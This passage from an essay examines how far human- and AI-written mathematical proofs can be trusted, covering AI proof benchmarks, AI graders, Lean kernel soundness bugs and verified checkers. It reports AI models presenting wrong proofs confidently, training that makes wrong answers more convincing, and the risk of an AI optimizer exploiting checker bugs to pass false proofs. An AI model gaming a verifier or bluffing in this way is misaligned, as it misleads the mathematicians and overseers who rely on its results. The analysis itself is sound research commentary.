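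Expertise can also hide a mistake. Browning and colleagues found that authors often rely on unwritten conventions that experts know, such as which of several meanings "Fourier transform" has. Experts fill in the missing information automatically and may never notice that it is missing. Leaving it out makes papers shorter and easier to read, but readers used to filling such gaps may also fill in a claim that the author needed to prove, as with the two meanings of "is not a square" in Fukui's manuscript.

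Experts make mistakes even in mathematics they write to be checked. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) cites a review by the research group Epoch AI that found errors in 42 per cent of the 350 problems in FrontierMath, which experts wrote to test AI systems. The figure doesn't carry over to journals, because these are problems with answers rather than published proofs.

### A thousand steps

Even a very reliable author will probably make a mistake somewhere in a long proof. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps, each is correct with probability 99.9 per cent, and the steps are independent. The chance that all of them are correct is

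0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

If each of N steps is independently wrong with a small probability p, the chance that the whole proof is correct is about e^(−pN). An author who is 99.9 per cent reliable at each step therefore has less than a 1 per cent chance of getting 5,000 steps right. To have a 99 per cent chance of getting even 1,000 steps right, the author would need to be 99.999 per cent reliable at each one.

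The model is crude because mistakes tend to cluster. An author who misunderstands a definition, for example, may misuse it several times. For a given average number of mistakes, clustering leaves more proofs with none. Still, the numbers are not absurd. If a typical paper in Bergman's reviews had 1,000 steps, which is only a guess, then an error-free rate of two papers in three would mean that each step was correct about 99.96 per cent of the time.

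But 37 per cent is only the chance that the proof is perfect as written. The theorem itself is much more likely to be true, for several reasons.

Many wrong steps are easy to repair. If nine out of ten are, the chance that any given step is fatal falls to 0.01 per cent, and the proof has about a 90 per cent chance of containing no fatal steps.

A theorem may also have more than one proof. If two independent proofs each have a 37 per cent chance of being perfect, the chance that at least one is perfect is 1 − 0.63², or 60 per cent. With five such proofs, it is 90 per cent. Real proofs are rarely independent, since they often share lemmas, but Roby's theorem on divided powers survived a broken proof partly because it had another.

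Mathematicians also test a statement on examples before they try to prove it, so they rarely try to prove statements chosen at random. Suppose nine in ten statements with flawed proofs are still true. The chance that the theorem is true is then 0.37 + 0.63 × 0.9, or about 94 per cent. False theorems that pass the tests on examples tend to fail only in cases nobody tried. The stability theorem for two Higgs fields failed only for borderline potentials, and the "miracle move" in quantum game theory worked against both moves that anyone would try first.

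Other people's use of a theorem is a less dependable test. A false theorem may lead to a contradiction with a known result, and someone may then trace the contradiction back to it, but it may also lead to more false theorems. In Bergman's first 51 reviews, two of the eight papers with incorrect results were wrong because they relied on other papers with errors. *Some instructive mathematical errors* (Brent, 2021) describes an error in a refereed journal that led at least one later author to make further errors.

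### What makes an informal proof reliable?

In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that confidence in a theorem comes from a social process in which people read the proof, doubt it, simplify it, teach it and use it. They concluded that formal verification could never produce the same confidence in computer programs. William Thurston made a related argument in the 1990s, in reply to a proposal by Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn to label speculative results clearly. He held that mathematicians produce human understanding, and that their reliability does not come mainly from formal checking.

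This describes the best cases well. Readers found Kempe's mistake and the gap in Wiles's first proof. Fukui adds Grigori Perelman, who posted three preprints in 2002 and 2003 and never submitted them to a journal. Other mathematicians accepted the work after several teams wrote long accounts filling in the details. The process can also be stricter than a journal. Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture appeared in a refereed journal in 2021, but most mathematicians have not accepted it, because Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix had reported a gap in 2018 that they thought no small change could repair.

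The social process of checking proofs fails when few people have a reason to look closely, as is usually the case. It can also fail when mathematicians are reading and using one another's work, as they were in the Italian school of algebraic geometry. From the 1880s to the 1930s, the school published celebrated work built on foundations that later mathematicians judged unsound. Some of its claims were false, including one by Francesco Severi that David Mumford refuted, and Oscar Zariski and André Weil had to rebuild the subject.

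The philosopher Jody Azzouni has defended a version of a second view, that a good informal proof is reliable because it indicates a formal one. The informal text can omit steps, but it has to give a competent reader enough to construct them. Much of Hilbert's geometry fits this description, since Scott's program could supply the missing steps from nine rules. The 20 optimization papers that Bai and colleagues formalized fit it too. Garg's true theorems with incorrect proofs do not, because a formal proof of each exists but the published argument did not indicate it. The view also leaves the calculation above unexplained. If a formal proof has thousands of steps and one bad step ruins it, it is unclear how a reader of a short informal text can be confident that one exists.

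Jeremy Avigad addressed this question in a 2021 article on the reliability of mathematical inference. He keeps formal proof as the standard of correctness and argues that mathematicians can meet it because they write and organize informal proofs to be *robust*. For example, they divide a proof into lemmas that readers can check separately, and they explain the main idea so that readers can repair a faulty step. Gouëzel and Shchur's repair of the Morse lemma supports this, since the overall strategy still worked without the inequality that turned out to be false. Robustness helps less with a proof like Fukui's, where the whole result depends on one claim.

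Silvia De Toffoli, also writing in 2021, asks when a mathematician is justified in believing a theorem. On De Toffoli's fallibilist account, an argument that looks like a proof to the relevant experts can justify belief even if it later turns out not to be one, provided that it is in a form that others can examine and correct. By this standard, mathematicians could reasonably believe Kempe's proof until Heawood refuted it, and Heawood could do so because Kempe had set out the argument clearly enough to be tested on a map. This seems right about Kempe, but it leaves open how often justified beliefs are true. It also depends on corrections reaching the people who need them. Someone new to a field who relies on a printed theorem may have no way of learning that the experts stopped believing it years ago.

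## How far can a convincing proof written by AI be trusted?

De Toffoli argues that an argument that looks like a proof to the relevant experts can justify belief in a theorem. AI systems learn to write from huge numbers of such arguments, so their incorrect proofs tend to look like proofs too. How far a reader should trust a convincing AI-written proof depends on how often AI-written proofs are correct and how often readers accept incorrect ones.

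### From olympiad problems to research problems

In early 2025, AI systems could rarely write a correct proof even for a school competition. For *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Ivo Petrov, Jasper Dekoninck and colleagues gave leading AI models the six problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, and expert judges marked the solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about 25 per cent of the points, and the other models less than 5 per cent. The models nearly always presented their solutions as complete, so readers could not tell from the confident tone whether a proof was correct.

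*BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) turned recent competition problems into plausible but false statements and asked AI models to prove them. GPT-5 did best, but still treated the false statement as true 29 per cent of the time.

Results were similar on more advanced material. In *GTBench* (2026), experts marked proofs in graduate-level graph theory, and every AI model except GPT-5 was correct less than one time in three. These were mostly older models.

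The best evidence about research mathematics comes from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contribute problems they have solved but not yet published. Anyone could attempt the first batch, in February 2026, and no one formally graded the solutions. According to Harvard FAS, the organizers found some of the AI solutions nearly impossible to vet, so for the second batch they ran the AI systems themselves and recruited about 30 expert referees.

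*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a test using ten problems, each with a human proof of at most eight pages. In preliminary tests of up to 30 minutes, several AI models had solved none of them. Four systems then had 24 hours, without human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the others were academic systems that direct publicly available models. They produced 39 solutions, which the organizers labelled with random animal names so that referees wouldn't know which system had written each one.

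Two or three referees rated each solution as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or deserving rejection. The first two ratings counted as a pass. If a referee was unsure whether an error was minor, the organizers asked whether an expert could fix it with enough certainty that nobody would need to review the correction. That question is a practical way to distinguish a gap that can be filled from a broken proof.

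For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a passing solution. On two others, the best solution needed major revisions, and on a problem in metric geometry no system made substantial progress. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* puts the best system's total at six or seven problems basically right. One passing solution, on whether a certain random process has at most one long-run equilibrium, took a different approach from the human proof and impressed the referees. Richard Schwartz contributed a problem about Möbius bands that resembled one he had already solved in print. Three systems solved the new problem by adapting his published proof, and several solutions copied its wording and labels without citing it. Ansatz, a system outside the official test, ran without web search. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted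 Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Ansatz passed on all ten problems, under grading that counted one partial solution as a pass.

The third batch followed on October 14, 2026, with five systems and ten new problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that a wrong solution could now score below zero, while a blank or an admitted partial result scored zero for correctness.

*From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the two batches because both the problems and the scoring changed. Still, by the second batch, in June 2026, the best systems solved most of a set of research problems, little more than a year after failing at olympiad problems.

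### Where the wrong proofs go wrong

The second-batch referees repeatedly found that AI solutions explained routine steps in great detail but glossed over the hardest ones. Some solutions cited "standard arguments" for a key step. Others cited papers that did not contain the claimed result, even though the academic systems tried to check their citations.

A convincing proof can be correct in nearly every sentence and still reach a false conclusion. Take the statement that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n. A "proof" could correctly work through every case from n = 0 to n = 39, since all forty values are prime, and then claim that the general case follows by standard arguments. That claim is false, because for n = 40 the value is 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

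A false claim in the middle of a proof is harder to spot. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out that every step after the false claim may be locally valid. Someone who checks only that each step follows from earlier ones will find nothing wrong in those steps.

Formalization has mostly exposed human errors in steps that looked routine, such as a misquoted theorem or a claim about which points lie between others. In an AI-written proof, detailed routine steps are poor evidence that the other steps are correct. It makes sense to check the steps with the shortest justifications first, and to look up the citations.

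Boldt (2026), in *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations*, suggests that the pattern arises because routine steps appear many times in an AI model's training text and new ideas do not. Boldt adds that training produces text that statistically resembles a proof but need not be one. This plausibly explains the errors, but it is a bad reason to dismiss a particular proof, since several second-batch solutions contained new arguments that worked.

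Even a solution that passes may contain errors. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* uses 16 of the second-batch solutions to test automatic error-finding, after leaving out one system whose proofs had too many errors. Thirteen of the 16 contained errors, 24 in total. The sample is small and selected, so these numbers don't give an error rate.

### Training for approval and training for checkability

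Developers often train AI models by rewarding answers that people approve. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues studied a side effect of this. They asked people with limited time to judge answers from a model before and after such training. The training made the answers more convincing but not more often correct. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points for questions about a long text and by 18 points for programming problems. Some of the wrong programs passed the tests people thought to try but failed others, much as n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39 but not for n = 40.

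Neither task was a mathematical proof. Nobody in the study trained the model to deceive, but the training rewarded approval, and a convincing wrong answer gets as much approval as a correct one.

The reward used to train an AI model can affect how easily people can check its solutions. For *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a large model to solve school mathematics problems while a smaller one learned to judge its solutions. The large model earned rewards for solutions the smaller one accepted, which had to be correct in its "helpful" role and wrong in its "sneaky" role. As training went on, people with limited time judged the helpful solutions more accurately and the sneaky ones less accurately. Training only for correct answers made solutions harder for people to check.

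So developers can train for checkable solutions, at least on easy problems, but they can also train for persuasive wrong ones, and a reader usually doesn't know which rewards a model received. More recent work suggests that producing persuasive wrong solutions is easy. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) built a procedure in which an AI model plants errors in a correct olympiad solution to lower it to a chosen mark, then criticizes and revises the result. When experts marked 50 of these solutions without AI help, their marks were within one point of the intended mark, on a 7-point scale, 83 per cent of the time.

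The third batch of First Proof used its scoring to discourage bluffing, because reading a wrong proof takes up an expert's time. A system that can detect its own failed proofs saves its readers a great deal of work, even if it solves fewer problems.

### AI systems as graders

If people are too slow to check every proof, AI systems could check them instead, but in *Proof or Bluff?*, AI graders overestimated the scores of the olympiad solutions by as much as a factor of 20.

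Ospanov and colleagues tested newer models on the same olympiad problems. They produced 48 solutions by planting errors by hand in correct ones, such as an unjustified use of a lemma. Two experts marked each solution from 0 to 7. The researchers measured agreement between graders with weighted kappa, which is 1 if two graders always agree and 0 if they agree no more than by chance. A disagreement of two points counts four times as much as a disagreement of one.

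The two experts reached 0.76, although they gave exactly the same mark only 58 per cent of the time. None of the 14 AI models reached 0.70, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme. Without those aids, the best model scored 0.53. Anyone judging a proof of a new theorem also lacks them, since no reference solution exists.

Three of the four models in the detailed comparison also graded too generously, even with the reference solution. On average, Gemini 3 Pro gave 1.4 points too many out of 7, Qwen3.5-27B 1.7 and Kimi K2.5 2.2, while DeepSeek V4 Flash gave 0.7 too few. Asking Gemini to argue for every possible mark from 0 to 7 and then judge the arguments raised its agreement from 0.45 to 0.63 and cut the excess to 0.3 points, but this method also requires a reference solution. All these models are weaker than the best of late 2026, so the figures probably understate what AI graders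 can now do.

Other work suggests that tuning an AI grader to accept fewer wrong proofs also makes it reject more correct ones. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) describes a grading procedure for research-level computational mathematics. With this procedure, the number of wrong written proofs an AI grader accepted fell by a factor of up to 2.5, but the grader also rejected more correct ones, and its overall agreement with human graders did not improve. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports a similar trade-off with panels of AI judges. Requiring every judge to approve a proof lets fewer wrong proofs through than a majority vote does, but it also rejects more correct ones. The best cheap judges did as well as the most advanced models on pass-or-fail decisions, at 1 to 10 per cent of the cost.

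### Three manuscripts and one sign

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model, with results on 372 problems. Fewer than half came with Lean code. The next day the company withdrew three manuscripts that had no Lean code, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. One of them concerns Weil classes on eight-dimensional abelian varieties, a test case for the Hodge conjecture. It is dated September 18, so OpenAI apparently had it for 18 days before releasing it.

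All three manuscripts failed because of a single wrong sign. It invalidated an argument in one, and the other two relied on the affected construction. A sign matters most where a proof needs two quantities to cancel. Suppose an object exists only if two contributions add up to 0, and an author calculates them as 3 and −3. If the second is really 3, the total is 6 and the author has not constructed the object. A later paper that starts from this object may reason correctly throughout and still fail to prove its result. A referee who reads only that paper would find no wrong step.

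Lean's kernel would have rejected the step with the wrong sign, unless the formal definitions contained the same mistake. The papers that depended on the construction would also have needed either a formal proof of it or an explicit hypothesis in its place. These checks cover only what someone has formalized, so Lean code that omits a paper's main theorem gives that theorem no support.

OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs, correcting statements and clarifying assumptions, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Responding to criticism, the company said it fixes errors when it learns of them and withdraws papers it cannot fix. It called this an iterative process, as with other research manuscripts.

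That is a fair description of how preprints work, but preprints depend on readers to check them. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman reports in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that the AI spent an average of three hours on each result. If an expert needed a week to check each manuscript, all 722 would take one person almost 14 years. Friedman objects that OpenAI treated the problems as solved on the day of release, before mathematicians could check the solutions.

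The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4 per cent of the total. This figure covers only problems found within three days, so it is weak evidence of how many of the others contain errors.

### Gaps that several AI reviews missed

*An Equidistribution Conjecture for Quotient-Closed and Submodule-Closed Subcategories* (Enomoto, August 2026) shows what happened when AI systems reviewed an AI-written proof and then formalized it. The paper studies *modules*, which are algebraic objects that can be built from indecomposable pieces. A module can be simplified by taking a part of it (a *submodule*) or by collapsing a part to zero (which gives a *quotient*). The conjecture concerns collections of pieces that are closed under one of these operations, meaning that the operation never leads outside the collection.

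A small case has three pieces, S, T and P, where P contains S and becomes T when one collapses S. A quotient-closed collection that contains P must also contain T. A submodule-closed collection that contains P must also contain S. The collections are:

| Size | Quotient-closed | Submodule-closed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the empty collection | the empty collection |
| 1 | {S}, {T} | {S}, {T} |
| 2 | {S,T}, {T,P} | {S,T}, {S,P} |
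| 3 | {S,T,P} | {S,T,P} |

There are equally many of both kinds at each size. Enomoto conjectures this for every algebra of a certain type with finitely many pieces, and proves it in several cases, including collections of up to four pieces.

AI systems did much of the work. Claude Fable 5 first suggested that the number of quotient-closed collections of size i equals the number of submodule-closed collections that leave out i pieces. The table also fits this pattern, but GPT-5.5 quickly found a counterexample. Fable 5 then proposed the present conjecture and gave the first proof for size three, and GPT-5.6-Sol gave the first proof for size four. Several independent AI reviews found no gap in either proof.

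On July 31 Enomoto asked GPT-5.6-Sol to formalize the paper in Lean. The next day, the attempt exposed gaps in both proofs. GPT-5.6-Sol repaired the arguments and formalized almost the whole paper in eight days. The conjecture holds for sizes three and four, so the AI reviewers had missed gaps in proofs of true statements.

Another problem emerged on August 9, when a comparison with the manuscript showed that two branches of the formal main theorem relied on extra hypotheses that did not follow from the paper's assumptions. Lean had accepted the proofs because they were correct proofs of a weaker result. Further work removed the hypotheses by the next day.

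Friedman draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a skeptic. Enomoto's AI reviewers were neither skeptical enough nor very independent. Enomoto lists Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol as reviewers of the manuscript, but two of them had written most of the proofs. AI models with similar training may often miss the same mistakes. Enomoto concludes that "their informal agreement is not a certificate of correctness".

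Yet GPT-5.6-Sol found and repaired the gaps once it had to write the proofs in Lean. It had been capable of finding them when it reviewed the prose, but that review had not forced it to justify each step.

### What a reader's acceptance is worth

Suppose that a careful reader accepts 95 per cent of correct proofs and 30 per cent of wrong ones. These figures are only for illustration. If a proportion p of the proofs that reach the reader are correct, Bayes' theorem gives the chance that an accepted proof is correct:

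0.95p / (0.95p + 0.30(1 − p)).

The result depends heavily on p. For 2,000 proofs:

| Correct proofs among the 2,000 | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Chance that an accepted proof is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 (nine in ten) | 1,710 | 60 | 97% |
| 1,000 (half) | 950 | 300 | 76% |
| 100 (one in twenty) | 95 | 570 | 14% |

The reader is equally careful in every row. Someone who mostly reads journal articles by established experts may be near the top of the table, and may stay just as confident when reading AI-written proofs that belong near the bottom.

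Catching more wrong proofs raises confidence in an accepted proof much more than recognizing more correct ones. Suppose one proof in twenty is correct and a reader accepts 30 per cent of the wrong ones, so that an accepted proof has a 14 per cent chance of being correct. Accepting every correct proof would raise that chance only to 15 per cent, while cutting the acceptance of wrong proofs to 5 per cent would raise it to 50 per cent. The Ramanujan Challenge procedure may therefore be worthwhile because it reduced the acceptance of wrong proofs, even though it did not improve overall agreement.

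The more persuasively AI writes, the less confident a reader should be that a convincing proof is correct. If training raised the acceptance rate for wrong proofs by 18 percentage points, as it did for wrong programs in the study by Wen and colleagues, the reader's confidence should fall from 76 to 66 per cent.

If a second reader also accepts the proof, the probability that it is correct rises from 14 per cent to 35 per cent, provided the two readers make their mistakes independently. If the second reader has exactly the same blind spots as the first, the probability stays at 14 per cent. Several AI reviews of one proof probably fall between these two cases.

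Readers also rarely know how many attempts came before the proof they are reading. OpenAI gave its AI model about 4,000 problems and got results on 372, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). If a system wrote a convincing attempt at each of 4,000 problems and 400 attempts were correct, the reader described above would accept 380 correct proofs and 1,080 wrong ones. For 95 per cent of the accepted proofs to be correct, the reader could accept only 20 of the 3,600 wrong ones, or one in 180. OpenAI's real numbers are probably much better, because a good system abandons many failed attempts itself. But how far the published results can be trusted depends on that filtering, which readers cannot see.

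Some results need little trust because anyone can check them by calculation. Boldt recounts that in July 2026 an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture with a short counterexample, which appeared on social media without explanation. The conjecture states that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant. A reader can check a counterexample by calculating the determinant and confirming that the map sends two different points to the same point. A reader who does this with a computer is very unlikely to accept a wrong counterexample, so it matters little how many attempts failed or how persuasive the author is.

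### Human authors and AI reviewers

Human proofs fail too, as the counts from Bergman's reviews and the *Annals* show. A few withdrawals among 722 manuscripts are unremarkable by that standard. Anyone who rejects every AI-written proof because AI makes mistakes would also have to reject most of the mathematical literature.

AI review also finds errors in human work, as it did for Castillo-Ramirez and in the MathArena study. This is consistent with Enomoto's experience. The reader in the calculation above catches 70 per cent of wrong proofs, which would be very useful to an author correcting a paper before publication, but that reader's approval is still weak evidence that a proof is correct when most of the proofs are wrong.

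Boldt argues that people who publish AI-written results should provide formal proofs of them. Boldt considers the objection that this is unfair because other mathematicians don't have to, and replies that these authors do much less work, so they should carry a heavier burden of proof. The requirement would also protect referees from large numbers of quickly produced papers. The work an attempt takes affects how many wrong proofs reach the reader, although it is not evidence about whether a theorem is true. A person who spends a year on a proof has strong reasons to check it and can't write many others, whereas an AI system can produce hundreds of attempts in that time, and a referee may see only the most convincing one.

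## What does a machine check guarantee, and how can the checker fail?

Persuasive writing does not make a kernel accept a wrong proof, so a machine check can be much stronger evidence for an AI-written result than a reader's approval. But "checked in Lean" combines several claims, any of which can be false.

### Four questions about a Lean proof

In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), published on November 12, Kevin Buzzard turned these claims into four questions to ask about any collection of Lean code, especially one written by AI. Torres (2026), in *No. 035*, condenses them roughly as follows:

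1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

Question 1 is about what a statement means, which no kernel can settle.

Answering question 2 carries a security risk, because compiling a Lean library runs its author's programs on one's own computer. Buzzard therefore compiled Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where hostile code can do no damage. His machine soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic he could make no claims about the work until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

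Question 3 matters because a large library can change what a familiar line means. Suppose that somewhere in a million lines the author redefines "prime" to mean "odd". The line "there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 is also prime" would then look like the twin prime conjecture, a famous open problem, but would be trivial to prove. An author could also add an axiom that makes the proof easy.

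Lean's `#print axioms` command shows the extra axiom but not the changed definition. A tool called comparator checks for both. Someone first writes a short "challenge" file that imports only Mathlib and states the theorem, with `sorry` in place of a proof. Comparator then checks that the theorem in the large library has the same statement, built from the same definitions, and that its proof uses only permitted axioms.

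The axiom list can also reveal a problem outside the kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes a very short bogus proof that Lean reported as checked. The fault was in the software that runs compiled Lean programs. Besides Lean's three standard axioms, the list for this proof had a fourth entry, showing that the proof relied on Lean's compiler as well as the kernel. An honest author may rely on the compiler to speed up a long calculation, so the entry is a reason to look closer but not evidence of cheating.

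When Buzzard wrote the guide, nobody had yet answered all four questions for many of the manuscripts that OpenAI had released with Lean code in October. He had no reason to think any of the manuscripts would fail.

### Small kernels and second checkers

Question 4 is the reason for keeping a kernel small. Mistakes in tactics can't let a false proof through, so people looking for dangerous faults can concentrate on the kernel and the software that runs it.

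Proof assistants protect the kernel in two main ways. In HOL Light and Isabelle, which follow a design by Robin Milner, only the kernel's own functions can create an object of the type "theorem". The rest of the program has to call those functions to produce a theorem, and it doesn't need to keep a record of the steps. Lean instead keeps the proof term, which a user can export to a file and check on another computer, using a checker that shares no code with Lean.

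The best-known independent checker for Lean is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust. A second checker helps if it does not have the same faults as the first. Nanoda should then reject a false proof that Lean's kernel accepts because of a fault. In July 2026, however, Lean's kernel and nanoda both accepted the same false proof.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

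The Collatz conjecture is about repeatedly applying a rule to a positive whole number: halve it if it is even, and otherwise multiply it by 3 and add 1. Starting from 6, the sequence is 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1.

On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" produced with the help of AI. It contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it. But the proof was invalid, and it relied on a fault that would have let the kernel accept a proof of any statement. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers posted a fix one hour later (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*).

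The two checkers failed for unrelated reasons. Lean's kernel left out a check that nanoda made, and the old version of nanoda left out a different one. The proof relied on both faults to get past both programs. Jeremy Chen had independently reported the nanoda fault, and nanoda had a fix a week before Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

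A third checker, lean4lean, had the same fault as Lean's kernel because Mario Carneiro had modelled that part on the kernel's code. So two checkers can fail together because one copies the other, or because each has its own fault and a single proof exploits both. They could also fail together if Lean's logic were inconsistent, as Frege's was, since every correct checker for that logic would then accept proofs of false statements.

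De Moura describes the bug as a programming mistake, not a flaw in the logic. Ordinary Lean code would not have triggered it, because an earlier stage of the software rejects the bad input. Some users suggested restricting what Lean code can do before it reaches the kernel. De Moura disagrees because an attacker can bypass the earlier stages, so the kernel has to reject bad input itself.

### Are independent checkers worth the trouble?

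Two days after the fix, Lawrence Paulson argued in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that the episode counted against Lean's design. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a false proof that a proof assistant's kernel had accepted. Exported proofs take up a lot of memory, and Paulson compared them to a spare car towed everywhere in case of a breakdown. In the Collatz case, the independent checker failed too. He also blamed the need to store proofs for the size of kernels like Lean's, which handle complicated kinds of definition that Isabelle and HOL Light leave to code outside the kernel.

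New evidence weakened the first part of this argument almost immediately. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to search Lean's kernel and found several more bugs. According to de Moura's account of August 1, nanoda caught all of them. The bugs came from a deliberate search, not from attempts to pass off false proofs, but they show that nanoda can catch errors that Lean's kernel misses. Paulson's point about size still seems right, since every extra task adds code to the kernel that could contain mistakes.

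Other proof assistants have had faults too. People using Claude found seven in Rocq, and Paulson notes that users have found soundness bugs in Isabelle. A few days before the Collatz bug became public, Lean (2026) released a fix for another kernel fault, which Patrick Hulin had discovered with GPT-5.6 Sol. That fault was less serious than the Collatz bug because it did not affect people who checked suspicious proofs with comparator, as recommended. In its release notes for the Collatz fix, Lean (2026) warns that comparator alone was not enough against that bug.

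### When the author is an optimizer

For years Lean's developers found very few soundness bugs, and these hardly mattered to mathematicians. People writing formal proofs wanted to know whether their theorems were true, and an honest mistake is very unlikely to trigger a kernel bug. But if an AI system searches for anything the kernel will accept, and a proof that exploits a bug earns the same reward as a real one, the search may end with either. An exploit is more likely when the statement is false or very hard to prove, because a real proof then doesn't exist or is difficult to find.

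Some made-up numbers show how much this changes. Suppose that each of two independent checkers has a 10 per cent chance of containing an undiscovered fault, and that an honest mistake happens to fit such a fault once in 100,000 times. The chance that a given honest mistake passes both checkers is

(0.1 × 0.00001)² = 10⁻¹²,

or one in a trillion. Now suppose that the author can find every fault that exists and combine them in a single proof. A false proof then passes whenever both checkers are faulty, which has a probability of 0.1², or one in a hundred. With five independent checkers it falls to one in 100,000. If all five share a fault, the other four add no protection against it.

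No AI system is known to have exploited a bug in Lean on its own initiative. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, has not seen an AI agent try this unless someone explicitly asked it to, only publicity stunts that made it look that way. According to *Can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug*, Kumar used a Lean soundness bug when launching his company, which uses Candle, a verified checker he co-wrote. Anyone who reviewed the proof that used the bug, including Claude, could tell that it was cheating. The post offers a wager that within a year a false Lean proof will get past both human and AI reviewers.

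A suspicious reader is much more likely to find a problem in a short file than in millions of lines, so we have to rely more on the checkers when an AI-written proof is very large. Lean's developers distinguish two kinds of fault. Only a hostile program running alongside the kernel can exploit the first kind, and checking an exported file on a clean machine deals with it. An exported proof can carry the second kind, so dealing with it requires a different checker.

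### Checkers that come with a proof

A *verified checker* comes with a mathematical proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. The argument uses a model, as consistency arguments for geometry do:

1. Interpret every statement in Lean as a set, and every proof of the statement as a member of that set.
2. Interpret the statement "false" as the empty set.
3. Show that whenever the checker accepts something as a proof of a statement, it really is a member of the corresponding set.
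4. The empty set has no members, so the checker cannot accept a proof of "false".

Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, first tried to build a checker that would justify each of its steps in this way every time it ran, but this was too slow. His next checker, con-leche, relies on a single proof that covers all possible inputs. Claude wrote both the program and its proof under Breitner's close supervision. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executes about 30 per cent fewer instructions than Lean's official kernel.

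This guarantee assumes that the set theory used for the model is consistent. Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so a bug in the kernel could in principle have let a false proof through, although anyone can run other checkers on it. The compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could also contain a bug. To guard against this, Breitner had AI translate con-leche into Rust and then proved in Lean that the translation, called con-ron, follows the same algorithm. Rust's compiler is unlikely to have exactly the same bug as Lean's, so a compiler bug should not affect both programs.

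Carneiro's project to verify lean4lean is older and follows the official kernel more closely. In August its proof did not yet cover the kind of definition involved in the Collatz bug. De Moura says Carneiro would have found the bug when he reached that part.

Since October, Lean has included the proof checkers nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron, and a single command runs them all in a sandbox. The main difficulty is the size of the largest AI-written libraries, one of which has over 50 million lines. De Moura says the present method of exporting and rechecking proofs does not scale to them.

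### The Riemann Hypothesis in 17 million lines

These checkers soon had their most important test. The Riemann Hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …

when the real part of s is greater than 1, and which mathematicians extend to all other complex numbers except s = 1. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that every other zero has real part 1/2, which would put tight limits on how irregularly the primes are distributed.

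On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis and its generalization to *Dirichlet L-functions*, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13, .... He had worked on it with Claude for months. The release consisted of a four-page note and 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with no paper. According to Fukui's summary of the note, Alpöge had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the argument and thought it would be wrong to post an enormous unreadable document. Torres reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

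Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year, and almost all of them are wrong. Given that record, even a careful reader's approval of a written proof would have been weak evidence. The release included no written proof to read, so its credibility depended on the checks.

Andrew Sutherland, a number theorist at MIT, began running them the same day. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, lists the results as of 22:05 UTC:

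| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | No errors |
| List the axioms behind the five main theorems | Lean's three standard axioms only |
| Compare the Mathlib files with the official copies | Identical |
| Lean's own kernel, file by file | Accepted every file |
| lean4lean, file by file | Accepted every file, five of them after a rerun with a higher limit on steps |
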